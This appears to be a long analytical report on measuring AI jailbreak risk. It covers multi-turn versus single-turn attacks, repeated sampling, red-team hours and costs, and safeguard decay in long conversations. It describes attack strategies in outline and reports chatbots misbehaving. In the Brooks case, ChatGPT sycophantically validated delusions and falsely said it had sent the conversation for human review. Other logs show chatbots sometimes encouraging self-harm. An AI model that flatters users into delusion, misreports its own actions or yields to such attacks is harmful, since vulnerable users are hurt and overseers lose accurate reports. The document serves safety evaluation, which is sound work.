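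*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) reports that failures rose more steeply with added turns under its own method than under older methods, whose curves often flattened early. Where a curve flattens, the chance of a first failure on the next turn has dropped close to zero, so more turns with the same method would produce few new failures.

Other results are closer to a constant risk per turn. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) used a language model to write attacks and revise them after each refusal. The program stopped at the first success or when it reached its turn limit. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, it succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. A language model judged the replies, without large-scale human review.

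Extra turns clearly helped the attacker in Reddy and colleagues' tests, where the success rate rose from 35% with one turn to 86% with five, but the increase could be due simply to having more tries. If every turn had the same 35% chance of success, five turns would give about 88%. To reach 86%, the chance over the other four turns need only average about 32%. The two figures therefore do not show that longer interactions wear down the model's defences, as Reddy and colleagues suggest.

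In Wang and colleagues' tests, the timing of successful attacks depended heavily on the method. Two of their multi-turn methods had similar success rates after ten turns, about 29% and 27% on average across six models. The first gained successes fairly steadily, which implies that the chance of success on each turn, given no earlier success, was roughly constant or rose slightly. The second had 39% of its successes in the first three turns, compared with the 30% that an even spread would give. These figures count only full compliance as success. If partial answers also count, the first method's rate rises from 29% to about 72%, so changing the definition of success can affect the reported rate more than adding several turns.

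*SafeDialBench* (2025) is the clearest report of risk rising over a conversation. Safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply, which the researchers attribute to the accumulated effect of harmless earlier turns. But a model has little chance to fail while the user is asking harmless questions, so a conversation that begins with them will show little risk at the start even if length itself doesn't make the model more likely to fail. To tell the two explanations apart, testers would need to make the same harmful request at different points in otherwise similar conversations.

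Researchers have also used survival analysis to answer different questions. Talokar and colleagues counted how many attack plans it took to break an agent, allowing up to ten turns per plan, so their curves do not show whether later turns are riskier than earlier ones. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) covers 36,951 turns from nine models, but it measures whether a model stops giving consistent answers under pressure, not whether it produces harmful material.

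Extending any of these curves to much longer conversations would be risky, because the same early results are consistent with very different later ones. Wang and colleagues stopped at ten turns, while Mindgard's conversation with Claude ran to about 25. If the method that reached 29% after ten turns had the same chance of succeeding on every turn, about 3.3%, it would reach 57% after 25. But if it could never succeed in the conversations still unbroken after ten turns, the rate would stay at 29%.

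## Is the cause the length of the conversation or the number of tries?

An attacker who gets ten turns instead of one also gets ten tries, because any reply might contain the forbidden answer. The attacker can also adapt each new message to the previous reply. If a person is writing the messages, experience probably matters more too, because they have more decisions to make. Turns, tries, adaptation and the effect of skill therefore tend to increase together, and any of them could raise the success rate in a multi-turn test.

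The right defence depends on the cause. If a long history weakens the model, a company can cap the length of a chat or train the model on longer ones. If attacks succeed because of the extra tries, a cap achieves little, because the attacker can open a new chat and ask again. The company would instead have to watch for repeated requests across all of a user's conversations.

### Scale AI's human testers

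The 2024 study from Scale AI changed all four at once. Li and colleagues had experienced human testers pursue 240 harmful goals against four defences, each added to the same small model, Llama 3 8B. Developers of such defences had reported single-digit success rates for automated single-turn attacks. Against one defence, Cygnet, the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of the goals, whereas its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Li and colleagues warn against comparing those two figures directly, because the automated result comes from the developers' own tests. They ran six automated attacks themselves on the other three defences, and the human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six attacks combined.

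The testers' 537 successful jailbreaks contain 2,912 prompts, or about 5.4 each. On the 240 goals, 91.62% of the successes took more than one turn. This doesn't show that the extra turns were necessary, because the testers had no turn limit and so had no reason to look for a single well-written message that might have worked.

The human testers also had other advantages over the attack programs. Most had already tested at least three leading models before those models were released. They could switch between three settings for how randomly the model chose its words. A second tester started afresh if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. So the study shows that these people were much better attackers than these programs, but not how much of their advantage came from conversation. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison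 for similar reasons. They suggest a follow-up in which human testers get only one turn, which would show how well skilled people do without a conversation.

### Merging a conversation into one prompt

A later study, *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), merged the human messages from each of Scale AI's successful conversations into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. The researchers made three merged versions of each conversation and sent these and the originals to four models. Nobody adapted the messages to the four models' replies in either format, so the comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of splitting the messages across turns. Five of the seven authors list AIM Intelligence, an AI security company, as an affiliation.

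| Model | Original conversation | Merged prompts, lowest to highest of three | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

Merging changed the success rate by between -7.8 and +14.3 percentage points. Averaged over the four models and three versions, the merged prompts succeeded 78.5% of the time and the original conversations 76.8%, so merging preserved essentially the whole effect on this measure.

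Ha and colleagues give more weight to the last column, where the merged prompts beat the conversations by 3.6 to 17.5 points. But in that column the attacker gets three tries with the merged prompts and only one with the conversation, so the comparison mixes the effect of extra tries with the effect of conversation length. They acknowledge that the result is a best case, since a real attacker may not be able to test every version.

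The table counts any reply that scored at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. If only a score of 1 counts, the merged prompts did worse than the original conversations in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the rate was 31.7% for the conversations and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the merged versions. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter, let through 66.1% of the conversations but at most 58.5% of the prompts in any one merged version. Conversation may therefore still help an attacker who wants a complete answer or has to get past a filter.

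The experiment also has a selection problem, because every conversation in the set had already worked on some model, and its author had found it by talking to that model. The results suggest that an attacker often doesn't need multiple turns to deliver an existing jailbreak, but may still need them to discover one.

### How far would extra tries go on their own?

The formula for resampled replies, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives the chance that at least one of k tries in a conversation succeeds. It assumes that each try has the same chance of success, p, and that no try affects the others. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 23% after five tries and 40% after ten. This increase comes only from the extra tries, with no change in the attacker's skill or the model's resistance.

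GPT-5.4 showed a ninefold rise in Cisco's tests, from 2.74% to 24.68%. Starting from 2.74%, the formula gives 13.0% after five tries and 24.3% after ten, so ten unconnected tries would account for almost the entire rise.

The same calculation can run backwards. If S is the single-turn rate and M the multi-turn rate, the number of independent tries that would turn one into the other is

k = ln(1 − M) / ln(1 − S)

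where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Independent tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 0.3 |

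It would take fewer tries to produce Gemini's 55-point jump than GPT-5.4's 22-point jump. For most of the models whose rates rose, five to ten tries would be enough to produce the increase, about as many as one conversation of ordinary test length could contain.

This does not prove that the number of tries was the cause. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal", and because they state no turn limit, the close match for GPT-5.4 at ten tries could be a coincidence. For Nova Lite, the same calculation gives a third of a try, which is meaningless. Whatever lowered its rate in the multi-turn test may have affected the other models too.

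### Asking the same question a hundred times

Researchers have also measured the effect of repetition alone, without conversation, adaptation or skill. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, without rewording them. None succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, a language-model judge counted at least one reply as a success for half of the requests.

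As usual, the result depended on how the replies were judged. It was 100% with a program that checked only for refusal phrases, partly because the program accepted incoherent replies, and 80% with a trained classifier. One of the researchers read the replies and estimated about 42%, which they describe as an informal estimate.

If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would mean a chance of about 0.7% per try. One pass through the 50 requests would then produce no successes about seven times in ten, so the original score of 0% was weak evidence of safety.

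Chouldechova and colleagues did something similar with 160 requests and 50 tries each on the same model. At least one try worked for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Chouldechova and colleagues also made the model's word choice unusually random, and they point out that some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests, such as one for tips on using dating apps, are not really harmful. Even so, researchers who claim that a jailbreak method works should first show that it beats repeating the same request.

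Both results come from an old, small model. They show that repeated tries alone can be enough, but not how often repetition would work on a current commercial model.

### When some requests are much easier than others

The formula also tends to exaggerate the effect of repetition because it gives every request the same chance of success. In practice, a model may answer one request readily and refuse another every time.

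Suppose that a tenth of the requests succeed on 27.4% of tries and the rest never do. The average success rate for a single try is 2.74%, the same as GPT-5.4's single-turn rate. After ten tries the success rate is only 9.6%, and more tries can never raise it above 10%. In the most extreme case, 2.74% of the requests always work and the others never do, so repeated tries don't raise the success rate at all.

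For a given average, repeated tries produce the highest overall rate when every case is equally difficult. The 24.3% calculated for GPT-5.4 assumes equal difficulty, so it is the most that repetition could produce. Ten tries could explain nearly all of GPT-5.4's rise or none of it, depending on how unevenly the risk is spread across cases, which the single-turn average doesn't show.

Ha and colleagues' results suggest that the risk can vary greatly between conversations. On Llama 3 70B, the three merged versions succeeded 63.1%, 62.6% and 59.2% of the time. If their successes were unrelated, at least one version would have succeeded for 94% of the conversations. The actual figure was 70.6%, so the three versions must have mostly succeeded and failed on the same conversations.

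In another example, from Nguyen and colleagues' data, one jailbreak method succeeded on 32% of requests when the model (Vicuna 7B) gave one reply to each prompt, and on 66% when it gave five. If every reply had an independent 32% chance of success, five replies would have succeeded on 85% of requests. Some of the gap between 66% and 85% could be luck, because there were only 50 requests.

Two settings of a model can even have the same success rate on one try and very different rates over many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The average chance of success per reply stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the replies became more random. Randomness made many of the vulnerable requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it raised others from almost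 no chance to a small one, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try to correct for this. They assume only that tries at the same request are independent, and let the chance of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. They estimate its shape from a modest number of tries, n, and then predict the success rate R(N) after a larger number, N:

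R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α describes the hard end of the range. It is small when many requests have almost no chance of success, and extra tries then help slowly. If R(100) is 60% and α is 0.4, the predicted rate after 1,000 tries is 84%. With α at 0.1 it is only 68%. According to the paper's abstract, predictions for 1,000 tries from 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a simpler method. (The introduction gives the error as 1.25.)

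Their work also shows that the ranking of attack methods can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method was behind another on the first try but ahead by the fifteenth. Someone who tested only one try would have misjudged which method was the greater threat from an attacker who keeps trying.

All of this assumes that one success is enough to count a request as broken. *The Great Pretender* (2026) requires every try to succeed, so its success rate falls as the number of tries increases. With an 80% chance of success per try, five tries give 33% under that rule and more than 99.9% under the usual one. The strict rule is useful for judging how reliable a jailbreak is, but the usual one suits a developer worried about a single dangerous answer.

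### Giving the attacker fewer queries

The evidence on tries so far comes from single prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested how much multi-turn methods depend on the number of tries. They ran five of these methods on four models, first with up to 50 interactions with the model per goal, then with at most ten interactions, no fresh starts and at most three retries per turn.

The success rates of three of the methods fell by between 12 and 36 percentage points. One of them dropped from 81.1% to 45.9% on GPT-5. The other two hardly depended on the larger budget, with changes ranging from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 5. One of these had a rate of about 24% on GPT-5 under both limits.

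For some multi-turn attacks, but not all, much of the apparent strength thus comes from the number of tries. The experiment can't show whether the turns themselves help, because every method used a conversation. It has no comparison group in which the attacker uses the same ten interactions for ten separate prompts.

### What a controlled test would look like

To separate the effect of turns from the effect of tries, a test would use the same goals, model and judge throughout, and give every attacker the same number of replies. With ten replies per goal, it could compare four conditions.

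| Condition | Conversations | Who decides the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request | Ten, with one turn each | Nobody: the request never changes |
| Rewritten request | Ten, with one turn each | The attacker, after reading each reply |
| Scripted conversation | One, with ten turns | The attacker, before it starts |
| Adaptive conversation | One, with ten turns | The attacker, after reading each reply |

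The most useful comparison is between the rewritten request and the adaptive conversation. In both, the attacker gets ten replies and learns from each, but only in the conversation does the model receive the earlier exchanges. If the conversation has a clearly higher success rate, the history itself helps the attacker; if the rates are about equal, it adds little. Comparing the scripted and adaptive conversations would show how much adaptation adds, and running the adaptive condition once with people and once with a program would show how the type of attacker affects the success rate.

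Nguyen and colleagues recommend part of this design. They want every jailbreak study to test the unmodified request with the same number of replies and model settings as the attack, in addition to the usual single try.

A ten-turn conversation and ten separate prompts both produce ten replies, but the conversation takes more compute because its history grows with each turn. It may also contain fewer real tries, since an attacker may use nine of the ten turns for harmless questions. Testers should therefore report the success rate for every reply limit from one to ten. They should also count deleted and retried messages as queries, and let the judge read all ten replies together in every condition, since an attacker can piece together an answer from separate chats as easily as from one.

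Such a test would also need many requests. By the usual formula, it would take about 1,100 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 25%, though fewer may be enough if every condition uses the same requests. Nguyen and colleagues had 50 requests, and Zhang and colleagues had 159.

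## What do hours of expert work measure that turns do not?

Hours of expert work are meant to cover the whole search for a jailbreak, while a count of turns or replies covers only the attacker's exchanges with the model. The attacker also reads about older attacks, writes software and discards ideas, and almost none of that work shows in the successful transcript.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak that works reliably. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, the head of its red team, compared such a jailbreak to a recipe that someone can reuse to get accurate, harmful information. Scale AI's human testers averaged 20.5 minutes per successful biology submission, but their task was easier because each success had to answer only one question.

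### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute compared two systems released six months apart. The earlier one took 10 minutes to break, and the later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The two finished attacks, both aimed at biological misuse, worked about equally well.

The expert in the 10-minute test could use a published weakness, whereas the 7-hour test required a new attack. Part of the 40-fold difference is therefore the extra time it takes to invent an attack instead of looking one up, and the first system might also have taken hours to break if nobody had published its weakness. But real attackers can look up published attacks too, so a system that resists those attacks is harder to break in practice.

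One search per system is also a small sample. If an expert had the same chance of success in every hour, a single 7-hour search would be consistent with a true average search time anywhere from about 2 to 136 hours (a 90% interval). Experts learn as they go, so real searches are less random, but a second expert could easily have taken 3 hours or 20.

The seven hours measure how long it took to get the system to comply at a high rate, whether or not its answers were accurate or usable by a novice. The Institute also expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. The figure therefore does not estimate how long an untrained person would need to get working instructions.

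### Providers, requests and access

The Institute also found large differences between recent systems from different providers, and even within one system. For these comparisons, it used a stricter standard that required the jailbreak to extract information roughly as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. Davies gave approximate times in his talk.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
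|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, by type of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 30 |
| Recent models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | About 10 |
| Open-weight and closed models | Not given | Not given | 15 |

The open-weight ratio comes from the written summary published with the talk. Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer cannot fix a copy it doesn't host.

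The 30-fold difference within one model means a single time for the whole model can mislead. A company can truthfully report that experts needed five hours, while a user gets a different kind of harmful answer in ten minutes. The Institute's testers found that, even within one subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

The Institute attributes the improvement mainly to the money and work that companies put into safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

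### Newer figures from 2026

The Institute has continued to time its attacks. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.5 system card that the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the Institute couldn't check the final ones because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore doesn't show how long the released version would have resisted attack.

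Expert attacks took seven hours for biological requests in 2025 and six for cyber requests in 2026, but these figures do not show that safeguards stopped improving. The subjects were different, and the team had more experience by 2026. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improved, and a more skilled team can make the same safeguard look weaker by breaking it in fewer hours.

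Other testers have used units that do not convert into hours. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score on a fixed set of attacks does not measure how long an expert would need to invent a new one.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI uses dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates what an attacker with its software would spend to find a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. (FAR.AI has also red-teamed safeguards for Anthropic, which makes Claude.)

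### The cost of finding a jailbreak and the cost of using it

FAR.AI says its prices measure how hard an attack is to find. The Institute's hours of expert work also measure this. Turns measure how much work the attack takes once it has been found, which neither prices nor hours do.

Suppose one technique takes 7 hours to find and then gets an answer with a single message. Another takes 10 minutes to find but needs a conversation of 25 exchanges for every answer. If the attacker pays F minutes to find a technique and u minutes each time to use it, then n answers cost

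F + n × u

At one minute per exchange, the totals are as follows.

| | One-message technique | 25-exchange technique |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find it | 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Exchanges per answer | 1 | 25 |
| Total time for 1 answer | 7 hours 1 minute | 35 minutes |
| Total time for 10 answers | 7 hours 10 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Total time for 50 answers | 7 hours 50 minutes | 21 hours |
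| Time for 50 answers if someone else supplies the technique | 50 minutes | 20 hours 50 minutes |

Hours of testing measure how hard a technique is to find, and turns measure how many messages it takes to use, so the two can correctly rank the same technique differently. The one-message technique looks like the smaller threat by hours, because it took 42 times as long to find, but the larger threat by turns, because anyone who has it needs only one message.

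In this example, the one-message technique takes less total time than the 25-exchange technique only if the attacker wants 18 or more answers. Anthropic has estimated that a weapons project would take dozens of queries, so the seven-hour search for the one-message technique would save that attacker time overall. If the person who found the technique publishes it, everyone else can use it without the search. The Institute's 10-minute test was similar, since someone else had already done the hard part.

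A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate, which neither hours nor turns measure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two jailbreaks. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other, so an attacker might get past the safeguards easily and then receive bad advice.

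A developer can also fix the weakness, so that the attacker has to spend time finding another, or ban the account before the attacker has all the answers. A technique that needs 25 exchanges per answer gives the developer's monitors more chances to notice the attack.

### What changes the number of hours

Davies called time-to-attack "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. The tester's skill affects how long an attack takes. FAR.AI's prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

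Tools may matter even more. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting, describes the AI Security Institute's red team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one system until it gave instructions for a lethal mixture. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A program can search while its operator sleeps, so a report that gives only human hours could make a large search look small. The report would also need to state whether those hours include building the program, which might be reused in many later attacks.

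The number of hours reported also depends on how success is defined. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that one tester took 30 hours to find a technique that got their final system to answer more than five of eight target questions. No tester found one that worked on all eight. The result is therefore a success after 30 hours if "universal" means most of the questions, and no success if it means all of them.

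### Thousands of hours without a jailbreak

Developers often publish the total hours spent by everyone who took part in a test, including people who found nothing. Anthropic has done so for its constitutional classifiers, programs that monitor conversations with Claude and block dangerous material. As the developer, Anthropic has an interest in reporting large totals, though it also publishes much of the detail needed to interpret them.

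The first total comes from a two-month bounty programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic invited 405 people and counted as active the 183 who sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. It offered up to $15,000 for a technique that would get answers to ten questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 submitted reports described a technique that achieved this, although nine described techniques that got answers to more than six questions at that level of detail.

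Sharma and colleagues gave a headline figure of "over 3,000 hours", and their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They counted the blocks of time in which each tester used the system, then calibrated the result against hours that testers reported themselves. They warn that this calibration could make the estimate too high.

The 4,720 hours come to only about 26 per active tester. Many testers presumably tried the same ideas, so the total is not equivalent to one expert working that long. The system they attacked was also too strict for normal use, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

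Anthropic then ran a different test, with eight questions about chemical weapons, which was open to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. That is also the number of people who passed the first question, so the count may leave out those who failed it. The system held for five days before four entrants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak.

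Two people working every hour of that week would have put in 336 hours, less than a tenth of the total. The 3,700 hours therefore measure the public's total effort, before and after someone succeeded, and greatly overstate the effort made by the people who found the successful attack. The demo was also easier than a real attack because an automatic grader showed people immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

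In a later summary, Anthropic says that testers found one universal jailbreak in a "bug bounty program". But the 2025 account says that they found it in the public demo and found none in the bounty programme.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four newer versions. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to draw out answers to all eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

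| Version tested | Queries | Universal jailbreaks in the test | Time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 4 | 27 hours on average |
| One check on question and answer together | 226,000 | 1 | 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 0 | None found |
| Final system | 198,000 | 0 | None found in 1,736 hours |

The table's figures of 27 and 1,736 hours aren't directly comparable, because the first is the time successful testers said they had spent and the second is everyone's combined time. The number of queries gives a fairer comparison. Testers found four jailbreaks in 695,000 queries on the first version. At that rate, they would expect about 1.1 in the final system's 198,000 queries, and they would find none about 32% of the time. The final system could therefore have had no jailbreaks even if it were no harder to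 break. The drop in partial successes, from 13 on the first version to one on the final system, is stronger evidence of an improvement, but a gap that large would still arise by chance about 12% of the time.

A search that finds nothing gives only a lower bound on the time needed. If the average search takes m hours, and success is equally likely in every hour, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is

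e^(−T/m)

With T at 1,736, that chance falls to 5% when m is about 580. An average below 580 hours would therefore be unlikely if the testers were as capable as the attackers who matter.

That condition failed badly in the test of the third version. Bounty testers sent 569,000 queries, nearly three times as many as the final system received, without finding a universal jailbreak. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues call the effort substantial but do not say how many hours it took.

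## Do safeguards weaken in long conversations when nobody is attacking?

An attacker has to put effort into every extra exchange, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may send thousands of messages without ever trying to make the model fail. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and researchers have collected long transcripts in which chatbots encouraged delusions or responded badly to talk of suicide. It is less clear how many of these failures are caused by the length itself.

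### What OpenAI has said and measured

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025. Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that the post followed news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. The post mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the family.

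OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a crisis line the first time the user talks of suicide, but much later in the same long exchange give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI gave no number of turns and no failure rate. Its explanation is also loose, since chatting with a model doesn't undo its training, though it can change how much that training influences the next reply.

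Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. OpenAI tested the models on conversations that were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The post doesn't say how many turns the conversations had, or whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it means 95% of replies, and failures are independent, only about 36% of conversations with 20 replies would contain no failure.

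OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, compares the August and October versions of the model but does not break the results down by conversation length, so it can't show whether safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional dependence. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly.

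OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives results for long conversations in which the risk becomes clear only gradually. After an update, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative increase, the earlier rate for suicide and self-harm cases was at most two thirds, because the new rate cannot exceed 100%. If it means percentage points, the earlier rate was at most half. ChatGPT had therefore been failing at least a third of the suicide and self-harm tests, some time after OpenAI reported 95% on a different set.

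All of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, has warned in a post that Santa Clara University quotes that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

### The Brooks transcripts

Adler has also analysed one very long case. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, came to believe he had discovered a powerful new form of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. It lasted three weeks, which averages about 14 hours a day.

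*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes the episode as lasting nearly a month. Adler read the transcripts with Brooks's permission and labeled some of them using automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

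This is good evidence that OpenAI had the tools to notice the problem. Adler told Nolan that the company's classifiers could detect the excessive validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on ChatGPT at the time. When Brooks asked for the matter to be reported, ChatGPT replied several times that it had sent the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this.

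Adler did not compare early messages with late ones, so the percentages do not show that ChatGPT became less safe as the conversation went on. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was prone to sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and may have agreed with Brooks just as readily on the first day. One case also cannot show how often this happens, especially one that became known because it went so badly. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

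Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 82 messages (41 exchanges) per conversation. The researchers labeled the messages automatically and caution that the labels are imperfect. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were labeled sycophantic. After users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it 9.9% of the time.

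Bad replies may also make conversations longer. In the same logs, a message from either side expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. If a study finds more failures in long chats, the reason could therefore be that failures lengthen chats.

### Three ways a long history could weaken a safeguard

One proposed mechanism is that early instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. Developers often place instructions at the start of the text that the model receives. To generate each new word, the model uses a process called attention, which assigns weights to all the earlier text. The weights add up to one, so a longer conversation spreads the same total over more text. If every word got equal weight, 500 words of instructions would get half the weight in a 1,000-word history and 0.5% in one of 100,000 words. Real models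 don't weight words equally and can learn to keep favouring instructions, so this example shows only the direction of the pressure. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text, so some providers summarise the older parts of a conversation, and the summary may lose details that mattered for safety.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* reviews research in which models lost track of information in long texts. It cites a May 2026 finding by Anthropic researchers that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when the actions came late in a long interaction. Failing to notice danger is related to failing to refuse, but is not the same thing.

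The second mechanism is consistency. Models learn to continue text in a way that fits what came before, including their own replies. Once a model has agreed that a user is a genius, another agreeable reply fits better than a sudden correction. The totals for Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations imply that roughly 70% of those with an earlier failure failed again at the third turn, compared with 16.6% of the others. But this gap could exist just because some models and topics were more prone to failure. A better test would give the same model the same conversation twice, once with a safe earlier reply and once with an unsafe one.

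A safeguard can also miss a pattern because it judges messages one at a time. A question about medicine doses is ordinary, but it means something else if the user was talking an hour earlier about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message may seem harmless on its own while the wider pattern is concerning. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that the system for sending sensitive messages to a more careful model worked "on a per-message basis" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system therefore made a new decision for each message, though it may have considered earlier ones in doing so. OpenAI reported gains in May 2026 after training ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs, which suggests that ChatGPT had been missing some of them.

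These mechanisms need different remedies. Adler suggests encouraging users to start new chats, and Microsoft forced them to in 2023 by limiting Bing conversations. A new chat removes the accumulated text and the earlier agreement, which should help with the first two problems, but it makes the third worse because it also removes the warning signs. OpenAI now tries to carry those over with "safety summaries", short notes about earlier risks that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In tests spanning several conversations, OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others, but it again doesn't give the starting rates.

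A late failure may also need none of these mechanisms, since more replies simply mean more chances to fail.

### Tests with simulated users

Researchers cannot ethically ask people in crisis to go through hundreds of exchanges with a chatbot that might harm them, so they mostly simulate the user. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), researchers wrote 2,160 scenarios informed by real cases and ran each on four models, producing 8,640 conversations that averaged about 18 turns. They wrote the user's messages in advance, so every model received the same messages, but the simulated user could not react to the model's replies.

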